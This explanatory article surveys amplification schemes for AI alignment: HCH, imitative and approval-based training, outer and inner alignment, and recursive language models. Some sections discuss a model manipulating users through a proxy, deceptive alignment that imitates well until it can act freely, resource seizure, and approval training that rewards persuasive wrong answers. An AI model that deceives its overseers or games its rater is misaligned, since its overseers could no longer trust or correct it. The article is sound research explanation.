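# Imitative, approval-based and debate-based amplification, and the wider space of amplification schemes

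## Amplification, distillation and HCH

Amplification is a family of proposals for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. A person works on a question with help from copies of the model in training, and the model then learns from this assisted person. As the model improves, the help improves too, so the training signal can keep pace with the model. Paul Christiano set out the idea in blog posts in the 2010s and then tested a version of it at OpenAI. Later proposals differ mainly in how the model learns from the assisted person. It may be trained to copy their answer, earn their approval, or win an argument that they judge.

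Ordinary machine learning needs some way to score what a model does, and the proposals are meant for tasks where a good score is hard to get. In the game of Go, a program can check who won, and for labelling photographs, people can supply the labels. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described harder tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where one person can neither do the work nor tell whether someone else has done it well. Their main example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model could learn to copy human opinions of the designs, but those may be far from the best available. It could also learn from how real transit systems turn out, but each data point would take ten years. In practice, developers often use a proxy that they can measure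 quickly, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a model that optimises hard for that proxy may learn to manipulate the users.

Let H be a human and M a model that answers questions. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. H may consult M several times and decides what to ask and how to use the replies. Amp(M) takes a question and returns an answer, as M does, so Amp can be applied again to the result. Amp(M) is usually better than M at answering questions, but much slower.

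Amp(M) is slow, so the second step, distillation, trains a fast model on a signal from it. The fast model can then answer new questions without rerunning the whole consultation.

### Two rounds on one question

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a human twenty seconds to answer the question "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" His example covers one round of amplification but extends easily to two.

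The first model, M₀, returns only noise, so Amp(M₀) is just H working alone. Suppose that in twenty seconds, with a reference book open, H can answer one simple question, such as how to quantify solubility (by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water), how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), or how much sugar does (2 kilograms). H cannot look up all three answers and compare them in that time. Distillation then trains a new model, M₁, on many simple questions paired with H's answers, until M₁ can give such answers by itself.

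In the second round, H faces the comparison again, now with M₁ available. H asks M₁ the three subquestions and uses the replies to write that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. Neither H nor M₁ could have answered the comparison alone, but Amp(M₁) can. Distillation then trains M₂ on the answers of Amp(M₁), and M₂ learns to answer the comparison directly. H can then treat the comparison as a single step in a larger problem, such as which of the two substances a factory could ship more cheaply in solution.

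Christiano and colleagues need H only to make Amp(M) outperform M by some margin, however inefficiently. If ten copies of the model working together do 10 per cent better than one copy, the model still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, which suits problems that a team of people could not tackle in parallel. H must also make value judgements. In the transit case, the subquestions cover usefulness, cost and possible risks, and to combine the answers H must decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh a cheaper system against a more reliable one. No outside measure settles these choices, so the objective is defined only by how H combines the answers. The hope is that the model learns this objective as it becomes competent.

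The paper tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. One task was to find where item x lands after k repetitions of a shuffle σ of up to 64 items. Because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), a system that can answer for k shuffles can answer for 2k by answering two k-shuffle questions in turn. A short hand-written program played H and split the questions this way, and a second model learned to predict the program's moves so that the experimenters could call the program less often. The main model learned to answer for two and three shuffles first, then for larger numbers, always slightly behind the amplified system it was copying. Across the tasks, it learned almost as fast as a model that saw the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written program, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of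 examples.

This is decent evidence that the loop can stay stable while its target changes, but as the authors say, it is not evidence that people can split up interesting real problems, since the program always had a correct split available.

### A framework with a replaceable part

Christiano describes iterated amplification as a very general framework that combines two procedures, each of which can take different forms. The first makes a model more capable, typically by splitting a task among copies of it. The second uses the resulting slow expert to train an efficient model. In principle, some simple and trustworthy reasoning system could even replace the human, H. The hope for safety is that amplification does not corrupt an aligned system, that distillation does not either so long as the expert is smart enough relative to the model it trains, and that amplification keeps producing experts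 that are smart enough.

The 2018 paper used supervised learning for the distillation step, training the model to predict the amplified system's output. It also described a reinforcement learning option, in which the amplified system defines a numerical reward and the model learns by trial and error to maximise it. Its authors suspected that many important applications would use this option. Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes a mixture in which imitation initialises each new model and reinforcement learning, with the amplified system inspecting the model's reasoning, provides most of the alignment guarantee. On this account, it is a misconception that the agenda consists of repeatedly copying an amplified assistant. Two researchers who both work on iterated amplification can therefore be training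 models towards quite different objectives.

### HCH

Suppose that distillation were perfect, so that each new model answered exactly as the amplified system before it: Mₙ₊₁ = Amp(Mₙ). Starting from the useless M₀, M₁ answers as H would alone. M₂ answers as H would after consulting people who each work alone, and M₃ adds another layer. After n rounds the model behaves like a tree of humans n levels deep. HCH is what lies at the end of this sequence, a question-answerer that amplification no longer changes:

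HCH = Amp(HCH)

HCH is a fixed point of the operator Amp. The name stands for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first published in January 2016, introduced the name and defines HCH through a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

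Suppose that in a finite version of HCH, each person has one day and can ask ten subquestions, and the tree is ten levels deep. The tree then contains about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years of work. When a reader asked what such a tree could do, paulfchristiano guessed that it could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, provided that its members could pass each other references to large objects. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader was also less optimistic, and pointed out that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

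The equation determines a single HCH only if every chain of questions eventually ends. If H forwards every question unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, Amp(M) gives the same answers as M for any M, so every question-answerer is a fixed point, including absurd ones. If H instead answers easy questions directly and otherwise asks only questions that are simpler in some well-defined sense, every chain ends. The simplest questions then have definite answers, the next simplest depend only on those, and so on up the tree. One commenter imagined a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to the next person up, which would also satisfy the equation. paulfchristiano agreed that without well-founded questions there is a whole class of solutions, and said he would not count on a method magically finding the right one. In the other post, he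 argued that repeated amplification from nothing converges, under some simple assumptions, to a point very similar to HCH. That point is uncomputable, though it has a short description in terms of H.

No real training run reaches HCH. Hubinger notes that even training by pure imitation leads to HCH only with a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. One could instead build an HCH approximator, a model meant to answer as HCH would, with some error. The original post distinguishes two kinds. A prediction algorithm could try to predict HCH itself, or it could predict what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm's own predictions, in which case errors at the lower levels feed into the answers above. The second kind will generally predict HCH less well, but it is easier to implement, and the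 training loop produces it.

HCH also describes answers, not the machinery that produces them. Training discards the tree of subquestions, so M₂ in the solubility example need not contain any trace of the three that H asked. Zhu lists the belief that a distilled model must at any stage think like a tree of people among the most common confusions about the subject. Not every amplification procedure has a tree as its limit. If H could ask only one question of one copy, the limit would be a chain, and if the procedure only gave H more facts, the limit would look nothing like HCH.

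### Weak and strong HCH

What the tree can do depends heavily on what the humans in it can send each other. In weak HCH they exchange plain messages. A person receives a question, sends subquestions, reads the replies and answers. Each message must be short enough for the recipient to read in the time available. Ought, a research organisation that studied how people break up tasks, reviewed Christiano's work in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The review points out that such a system fails at a task as routine as sorting a list of a million elements, because the list is too long to send to the first person.

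Strong HCH removes the limit with pointers. A pointer is a short label that stands for an object of any size, and a person can open it, open part of it, or pass it on unread. To multiply 351 × 5019 in the plain version, H asks someone for 300 × 5019 and spells out both numbers. With pointers, H can ask for 300 times "the number behind label 1", and the next person can forward the label without looking at the number. A person who has to summarise a book can receive its first few sentences and a label for the rest. Pointers can also refer to people in the tree, so H can return to someone with a follow-up question or tell a third person whom to ask. Zhu describes the same arrangement as agents who communicate directly and share an external memory.

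Ought observes that recursion and pointers together are enough to carry out any computation, with each person performing one small step on a record that nobody reads whole. A puzzle from paulfchristiano shows why this is useful. Suppose that H has never met calculus and has one day to help write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nothing could bring H to understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to belong to the group as a whole rather than to any one member, yet the members must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Zhu thinks a comparable task, building a rocket without knowing calculus, sounds too hard for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where knowledge builds up in the shared memory and people work like ants in a colony, though Zhu is unsure how the details would go. The drawback is that a worker in such a system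 need not understand the whole task, and the more of the work passes through records that no person reads, the less reassuring it is that every worker is human.

According to Zhu, most people who write "HCH" mean weak HCH, while Christiano came to mean strong HCH. A claim about what HCH can or cannot solve therefore needs to specify which version it means. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* accordingly treats the versions with and without pointers as separate cases.

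### Outer and inner alignment

Comparing training schemes requires a way to judge whether a scheme has the right objective. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Hubinger describes outer alignment as the question of whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise for that loss. This question is vague, and Hubinger has given a more precise version of it, "outer aligned at optimum".

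Let 𝓜 be the set of all functions from the set X of possible inputs to the set Y of possible outputs. A loss function L assigns a real number L(M) to each M in 𝓜. The loss function is outer aligned at optimum if every M* in 𝓜 that minimizes L is at least trying to do what we want.

The word "every" makes this definition demanding, since one malign model that ties for the lowest loss is enough to fail the test. HCH would make honest mistakes, as any group of people does, and Hubinger uses the word "trying" so that these do not count as misalignment.

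Hubinger uses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to justify studying the optimum even though no model will reach it. A loss that works well for today's models may stop tracking what we want as stronger models optimise it harder. If every perfect minimiser is aligned, the link between loss and goal is known to hold at the extreme. That almost entirely rules out failures where the link breaks at extreme values and failures where loss and goal merely happened to vary together. Two other kinds of failure can still occur before the optimum is reached. Selecting for low loss also selects for whatever noise separates the loss from the goal, and a model with aims of its own may deliberately exploit the difference between them. The guarantee is therefore modest, because the definition does not imply that a model close to the optimum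 is close to aligned, and any model trained in practice will be at best close to the optimum.

The definition also faces the objection that almost no loss function satisfies it. For any model that minimises the loss, we can imagine another that gives the same output for every input but first breaks into the computer's operating system, or simulates suffering minds as part of its calculation. If the loss depends only on outputs, the second model scores just as well, though it is plainly not doing what we want. One solution is to let the loss depend on more than the output, for instance on the model's internal workings. Hubinger prefers to count every channel through which the model can affect the world as part of its output. The loss can then penalise the break-in as a different output. This helps less with the suffering minds, because that harm need not leave the computation through any channel.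 The definition works best as a test of which outputs a loss favours, with harm inside the computation left as a separate problem.

Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. A model can score well throughout training while pursuing a different one, so a sound loss function does not guarantee inner alignment.

### Four answers to one question

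An invented example lets us compare the training schemes on the same numbers. A question has four candidate answers, each with a true quality between 0 and 10. Three judges score the answers on the same scale: a human with light assistance from a weak model, exact HCH, and an HCH approximator. Answer a is what HCH would write. Answer b is a better idea that people would recognise but not come up with. Answer c is persuasive but wrong. Answer d is a string of characters that exploits an error in the approximator.

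| Answer | True quality | Lightly assisted human | Exact HCH | HCH approximator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: what HCH would write | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| b: better, recognisable, but not what people would produce | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| c: persuasive and wrong | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| d: exploits an error in the approximator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

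## Imitative amplification

In January 2020, Hubinger defined imitative amplification as the class of training procedures that try to produce a model as close to HCH as possible. The simplest procedure in the class trains M to write what H would write after consulting M. As a loss function:

L(M) = the average, over questions q, of d(M(q), Amp(M′)(q))

Here M′ is a frozen copy of the model from the previous round, and d measures the distance between two answers, with d = 0 only when they match. H answers q with help from M′, M answers q alone, and training moves M's answer closer to H's. H does not grade M's answer and does not need to see it.

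M′ has to stay frozen because training could otherwise bring the answers closer together by making the assistant less useful, so that H has only short and predictable things to write, rather than by making M a better copy of the assisted human. Hubinger points out that a model that chose its answers for their consequences might deliberately simplify its replies to make H easier to predict. Christiano and colleagues used a looser form of freezing in their 2018 experiment. The copy that helped produce the targets was a running average of the model over about 1,000 training batches, which seemed to make training more stable.

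H also does not have to answer every training question. Hubinger notes that M can take H's place on a fixed share of questions, or whenever M is confident, with effectively the same result.

### Why perfect copying leads to HCH

Suppose every round brings the loss to zero on every possible question, so that Mₙ₊₁ = Amp(Mₙ), and that H always reacts the same way to the same information. Then the models approach HCH. A question has depth 0 if H answers it without asking anything. Otherwise its depth is one more than that of the deepest subquestion H would ask about it in HCH. We can show by induction that Mₙ agrees with HCH on every question of depth less than n.

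The first step is M₁ = Amp(M₀). On a question of depth 0, H asks no subquestions, so the noise from M₀ doesn't affect the answer. M₁ gives H's own answer, which is also HCH's answer.

Now suppose the claim holds for Mₙ, and take any question of depth n or less. H's first subquestion has depth less than n, so Mₙ answers it just as HCH would. H now has the same information as the person at the top of HCH, so H asks the same second subquestion, gets the same reply, and eventually writes the same answer. Training copies that answer into Mₙ₊₁, so Mₙ₊₁ agrees with HCH on every question of depth n or less.

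In the solubility example, "how much salt dissolves in a litre of water?" has depth 0, and M₁ answers it correctly. The comparison of salt and sugar has depth 1, and M₂ is the first model to answer it correctly. The question about which substance a factory could ship more cheaply has depth 2, and M₃ is the first model to answer it correctly.

The proof requires zero loss on all questions, including subquestions that nobody would ask for their own sake. Christiano and colleagues likewise note that in real training, the training set must cover every question H might ask along the way. They could arrange this for their small tasks, but the designers of a realistic project would have to build such a set. Hubinger's requirement of unlimited data and an unlimited model also applies. The data must keep growing during training, and so must the model, because an answer at depth n can summarize the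 work of a tree whose size increases exponentially with n.

Small copying errors can also build up. Suppose H asks three subquestions at every level and needs all three replies to be right, and M miscopies 1 per cent of answers. The error rate is at most 1 per cent at depth 0, 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 per cent at depth 1, 13 per cent at depth 2 and 40 per cent at depth 3. This is a worst case, since a careful H can notice that two replies conflict and ask again.

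In the four-answer example, perfect imitation produces answer a, which has a true quality of 6. The judges' scores do not affect the result. The model does not produce b, even though exact HCH would rate it at 9, because HCH would not have written it. For the same reason, the model has no tendency to produce c or d.

### Is HCH aligned?

Hubinger's argument for the outer alignment of this loss has three premises: we know the optimum is HCH, HCH contains only humans, and developers can choose those humans and tell them how to work. If these hold, the optimisation in the system comes from people who are trying to help, and Hubinger thinks there is a strong case that such a system is aligned. He calls the question complicated and does not claim to have settled it.

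The premise that we know the optimum is mostly sound, but it has a gap if H sometimes forwards questions unchanged. Amp then has many fixed points, and each has zero loss when it serves as its own assistant. If even one is malign, such as the "universal answer", the loss is not outer aligned at optimum. Training upwards from M₀ avoids this problem if H always asks simpler subquestions, so the premise already depends on H following instructions. We also know the optimum only in the sense that we know what HCH consists of, since nobody can work out what it would say about a hard question.

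HCH does contain only humans, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. One commenter on Hubinger's argument observed that human society also consists only of humans, yet often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. The tree could also carry out a computation whose result no member chose. With pointers, its members can execute any program one step at a time, including a search through millions of strings for the one that people find most convincing. In the four-answer example, if H told the tree to run such a search with the lightly assisted human as the rater, the tree would return c, which that human scores at 10.

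Hubinger replies that developers can tell the humans not to run arbitrary programs. William Saunders, an alignment researcher who discussed amplification with both Hubinger and Christiano, objected that the argument depends heavily on this instruction. Developers would also have to forbid H to search for the text that earns the most approval, and writing such rules without crippling the system could take a lot more alignment work. Saunders worried that many problems can't be solved without this kind of search, such as finding better ways to split up problems than people already use. He agreed that imitation is probably safer by default for problems that can be solved without search, and he would use it as far as possible.

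Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, questioned the premise about instructions from the opposite direction. If developers may give any instructions they like, they can tell everyone in the tree to answer simple arithmetic questions and refuse everything else, which makes HCH perfectly safe but almost useless. The statement "HCH is aligned" therefore means little until someone specifies how capable that HCH has to be.

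Hubinger accepted the point and restated his view that an HCH made from real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He prefers to discuss HCH for a particular H, because nobody knows what strange instructions a given level of ability might require. His bet on alignment is reasonable, but it shifts much of the risk to whether HCH is capable enough. For example, if HCH can't reproduce flashes of insight, then, as Hubinger says, imitative amplification would fail at any task that needs them. Developers who found that out would be under pressure to relax the rules that made the tree safe.

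### Inputs that corrupt the tree

HCH could also go wrong when everyone in it means well and follows the rules. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes inputs that corrupt whoever reads them, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A corrupted person might try to sabotage the system and pass the same input on to others. An attacker could hide the input in the original question, or someone in the tree could come across it by chance.

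A larger tree makes this worse. The finite tree described earlier has about 1.1 billion people. If each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least one is corrupted is about two in three. A corrupted person at the bottom controls only one reply, so the damage depends on whether that reply can corrupt its reader too.

Christiano's proposed defence is to restrict what each person reads. Under this restriction, a person, whom Saunders calls a low-bandwidth overseer, may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set and must pass anything larger along without reading it. Developers could then try to verify that nothing in the set corrupts the overseer. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders translates these sizes into strings of about 5 and 20 lower-case letters, or phrases of about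 two and seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much of the input as that time allows.

The restriction to low bandwidth considerably limits what overseers can do. If a person can receive only finitely many inputs, a lookup table of their responses could in principle replace them, so a tree of low-bandwidth overseers can do only what a tree of lookup tables can do. People translate sentences and recognise faces using knowledge that they cannot put into words, and much of it is useless to someone who sees only a fragment of the sentence or image. Christiano thinks that the tree could still classify an image of a cat by breaking claims about pointed ears down into claims about single pixels, but people recognise cats in a very different way. Saunders concludes that humans would first have to work out explicit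 methods of reasoning, which the AI would then learn.

Explicit methods can be unsafe. For example, H might split "what does the user want me to do?" into "what are the user's values?" and "which action is best by those values?". Saunders warns that this produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, and that model could be wrong.

This leaves a tension in the argument for HCH. Hubinger has high-bandwidth overseers in mind and doubts low-bandwidth ones could do much, but this means his appeal to ordinary human good sense applies to the version most threatened by corrupting inputs. Someone who finds the high-bandwidth version intuitive and counts Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth version as further evidence is combining support for two different systems. The tension may be resolvable, because Christiano thinks high-bandwidth overseers might be usable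 if training could guarantee the final model's worst-case behaviour even with an insecure overseer.

### When the model cannot copy its overseer

Amplification works by making Amp(M) stronger than M. After enough rounds, the assisted human may do things that a model of fixed size lacks the capacity to reproduce. According to Wei Dai's summary of an email discussion, this capacity gap was Christiano's main worry about imitation, and it helps explain why he and Ought moved towards approval-based training.

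In *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital, Christiano shows how imitation can produce useless behaviour when the imitator can't copy a human exactly. A human teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the human's failures almost exactly. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is therefore to fail every time.

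Let s be the share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly; it fails in the rest. The human never stacks slowly, so the two can match only when both fail. If their trials are independent, this happens with probability 0.05 × (1 − s), which is highest when s = 0. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the human's, is infinite if the robot ever does something the human never does, so it is infinite for every s above 0 and about 3 at s = 0. Under either measure, the robot learns to drop the blocks, although we wanted it to stack them slowly.

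A language model could fail in a similar way. Suppose an amplified mathematician usually writes a long, correct proof but occasionally writes "I could not solve this". A model that cannot produce the proofs can still copy that sentence word for word. It could also learn to write invalid arguments in the style of a proof. Imitation was appealing because the model would never do anything that H would not do. As Christiano points out, that guarantee no longer holds when exact copying is impossible, and in the robot's case we would not even want it.

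Hubinger suggests two ways to help imitation compete with other training methods. Developers can give important questions more weight in the loss, and they can use active learning to choose the most informative questions. If every question keeps a positive weight, the loss is still zero only for a perfect copy, so the optimum remains HCH. These techniques address the objection that imitation uses too much of a limited model's capacity on trivial examples. They do not help the robot, which faces the same task in every trial and cannot do it in three seconds however heavily the task is weighted.

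Wei Dai's suggestion deals with the robot more directly. The overseer could simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child. H would try a more difficult demonstration, watch whether the model learns from it, and if not, back off and try another way to improve performance. For the robot, H would stack the blocks in ten seconds. However, the model would then be learning from a simplified H, so the limit of training would no longer be the original HCH, and someone would have to judge which simplifications keep the part that matters. Wei Dai reported that he got no reply to this idea.

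Christiano responded by falling back on maximisation. The model could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the human was trying to achieve and then pursue it, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. He called this sensible but still hoped to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested imitative amplification before it had that name. Their five tasks needed different rules for splitting questions and different numbers of calls to the hand-written program that stood in for H.

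| Task | How the program split a question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item lands after repeated shuffles | Ask twice about half the number of shuffles | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable in a sequence of 64 definitions | Look up its definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
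| Find the shortest route in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | Find the first stop, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over every bit string that fits a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Four processes ran in parallel. The first recorded the program's decisions while it answered questions with the model's help, and the second used those records to train another network to predict the program's decisions. The third used that network and the model to produce new question-and-answer pairs, and the fourth trained the model on those pairs. Problem size started at 8 and increased one step towards 64 each time the model reached 85 per cent accuracy on its current training data. The program could also look up simple facts, such as where one shuffle sends one item, and it returned a question mark if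 the replies to its subquestions were inconsistent.

The accuracy curves show errors building up slightly. The model was less accurate than the amplified system at every depth. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at a given depth than the model was at the depth below, because it needed several correct replies at once. These drops in accuracy were small enough for the model to learn all five tasks.

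The experiment provides much less evidence about the capacity gap. All five tasks had exact solutions that the network could learn, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model has to imitate something beyond its capacity. And since the program followed a fixed rule, it could not be corrupted, misread an instruction or start a search. The experiment therefore doesn't help answer whether HCH is aligned.

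### Recursive language models

Recent systems are closer to HCH in structure than the 2018 networks were. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a language model handle a very long prompt by storing it as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model receives only the prompt's length, a short extract and instructions for reading more. It then writes code that opens parts of the prompt and calls further models on them. The variable works like a pointer in strong HCH, since the model can pass on a very large text without reading it.

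The extra levels can help a great deal, but they can also hurt. On a benchmark of 20 questions that require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 with the programming environment but no calls to other models, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 with three. On a related benchmark, however, the open model Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute its trouble at greater depths to syntax errors, which the lower levels reproduce. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication with two other open models, also found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and badly formatted output.

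Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work in this way. They filtered runs of the much larger Qwen3-Coder down to 1,000 and trained the small model to imitate them. Its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent, and it ran more than three times as fast. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses training data from a teacher model that worked through chains of artificial tasks and handed each new task to a fresh call. Of 2,809 calls, the researchers kept 2,277 whose answers passed an automatic check and 202 that stopped correctly after two failures.

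This training is imitation of decomposed reasoning, but it differs from imitative amplification in what the student copies. The small model learns how to delegate from a larger model, and it still has to make all the calls in use. In imitative amplification, it would copy the final answers of a system built from its own copies, learn to give those answers in one step, and then repeat the process with the improved model. This repetition could make a model better than any existing teacher. The recursive systems also have no human at the nodes, so Hubinger's argument that HCH contains only humans does not apply to them. Where an automatic check replaces H's judgement, the method works only on tasks that already have a good way to score answers, while amplification was meant for tasks that lack one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that existing models could bootstrap their own recursive training,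 which would be a step towards the original loop.

Theoretical work on these systems has encountered some of the same problems as HCH. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that calls itself in a fresh context and gets back only the answer. If some call never returns, the model's output is undefined, just as HCH has no definite answer when a chain of questions never ends.

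Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared this kind of recursive model with an ordinary one that reads the whole record of the reasoning. On problems like those in training, the ordinary model matched the recursive one once it had enough data. On records only modestly longer, its accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate. The ordinary model had learned shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer throughout the training data. In HCH, every person sees only their own subquestion, which rules out this kind of shortcut. The distillation step doesn't rule it out, because M must answer the whole question at once. A model that matches Amp(M) on every training question may still have learned a rule that fails on other questions.

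### Does a trained imitator imitate?

Even if HCH is aligned and a model has the capacity to copy it, training might produce something else. One version of the debate starts from Bob, a clever researcher everyone trusts. If we could copy his brain into software and run it a million times faster, the copy could do a million years of thinking about AI safety in one year. We cannot, so the proposal is to train a model on what Bob does and use the model instead.

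Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing sceptic of such schemes, objects that the copy of Bob will not be good enough. He expects someone to build a dangerous AI by an easier route many years before models can imitate Bob faithfully enough to stack into a large tree. He thinks the flawed imitations that come earlier would kill people once they were scaled up to vast amounts of work. He also thinks that enough layers would eventually break even a perfect copy of Bob, but that HCH schemes would fail long before that.

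Hubinger agrees with part of this. He thinks a model is not safe to amplify, and perhaps not safe to train, if all we know is that it behaves like Bob, because it may have another goal that happens to produce the same behaviour. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks some fairly simple kinds of agent really do aim to imitate, and do so safely. Such an agent's goal would concern which answer it gives, not the state of the world afterwards, so it would gain nothing by seizing more computers to improve its predictions. Yudkowsky questioned why this would stop the agent from seizing them. Hubinger cites a proof that the usual incentives to gather resources disappear when a goal concerns only actions and observations, though he concedes that some problems remain and that training would still have to find such an agent.

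Hubinger proposes that Amp(M) inspect M for deception whenever the training target changes, so that the overseer is always at least as strong as anything M has learned to copy. He also recognizes a weakness in this safeguard. M may become stronger than its targets by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and it must do so for the method to use a practical amount of compute. Even a stronger overseer might not notice that a model is hiding something.

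Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think most of this worry is misplaced. They reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would be an extinction risk, two from Yudkowsky and one from work by Hubinger and others. They also argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would let everyone die. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it probably wouldn't take control and let everyone die.

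Yudkowsky argues that a model that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, and that this planner might discover that taking control best serves its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner inside a model only computes a plan. If the model is predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers, the planner might list the emails to send, but the list has no effect until something sends them.

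Cohen and Hutter spend longer on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a part of the network with its own goals imitates well during training in order to act freely later. They argue that such a part could not protect itself from changes during training. Some other part of the network has to do the imitating, and the deceptive part's only useful contribution is to approve the result every time. A constant would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the deceptive part. They also argue that this part would have no reason to think its choices could affect the outside world, since it would never have observed them doing so. This is a serious reply, but it relies on training to remove whatever does not improve predictions, which real training does not always do.

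A critic of the short argument pointed out that no human has ever had the power to control everyone, so we cannot learn from history what people would do with it. The critic still thought imitation was likely to be safe, because an imitator of humans is unlikely to acquire such power. This reason is weaker for amplification, which is meant to go well beyond what a person can do.

Developers also use imitators to restrain other systems. Many train a language model by reinforcement learning and penalise it for drifting too far from a model that only predicts. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, found that this penalty does not reliably keep the trained model's behaviour within what the trusted humans would do.

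Cohen and Hutter's argument fits the first round of imitative amplification best, because M₁ copies a person working alone and there is plenty of evidence about how people behave. By the tenth round, the target is a person with an assistant that stands in for a very large organisation. No such organisation has existed, so we have no record of its behaviour to show that a faithful copy would be safe.

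## Approval-based amplification

Approval-based amplification keeps the assisted human but gives them a different job. M writes an answer, H rates it with help from a frozen copy M′, and training adjusts M to earn higher ratings. Hubinger puts a procedure in this class if its loss comes from an amplified overseer's approval. The simplest one has this loss function:

L(M) = −(the average, over questions q, of R(q, M(q)))

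R(q, x) = Amp(M′)("How good is x as an answer to q?")

The minus sign turns a high rating into a low loss. Unlike in imitation, H has to read M's answer, so M can raise its score by giving a better answer or by influencing H more strongly. The assistant M′ stays frozen during a round because training could otherwise raise the ratings by making M′ more flattering about M's answers.

M also has to learn to help with the rating. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, a post that compares the two kinds of amplification, William Saunders (William_S, 2019) notes that if M learns to pick good moves in an Atari game, it isn't obvious why this would make H any better at judging moves. Unless H gets better at judging, the next round has little to add. He answers that judging a move breaks down into further questions, such as "what is the most useful information about the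 consequences of this move?". Training can improve M's answers to these questions too, by having H rate how useful each answer is. The training questions therefore have to include the ones that H asks while rating.

### A one-step reward

Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of actions. If a chess program loses after forty moves, for example, training has to determine which moves caused the loss. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments on William_S's post that this difficulty seems absent here, because M gives one answer and receives one rating, and nothing later affects the reward. He asked why anyone would use reinforcement learning in this case.

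Christiano replied that one could also call the problem a contextual bandit, where a learner is given a situation, chooses one option and sees only that option's reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. But a language model generates its answer one word at a time, and H rates only the finished text. Shah restated this as a sequential problem in which the state is the question plus the answer so far, each action adds a word, and the reward is zero until the last action, which earns H's rating.

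This is why developers would use a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE. It samples an answer x from M and changes M's parameters in this direction:

(R(q, x) − baseline) × ∇ log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that M gives answer x, and the baseline is an estimate of M's expected rating. Training makes answers rated above the baseline more likely and those rated below it less likely. The method doesn't require a model of how the rating depends on the words, so the rater can be a person.

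In the four-answer example, suppose M starts by giving each answer equally often and the lightly assisted human does the rating. The average rating is (6 + 8 + 10 + 1)/4 = 6.25. Answers b and c are rated above this average, so both become more common and the average rises. Once it passes 8, b is below average, and only c continues to become more common. Training ends with a model that gives c, the persuasive wrong answer.

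Hubinger calls approval a myopic signal, meaning that it gives M no incentive to accept a lower rating now for a higher one later. Myopia doesn't limit how strongly training can optimize M's answer within a single step. An answer can be thousands of words long, and M can tailor every sentence to its effect on H.

### Approval-directed agents

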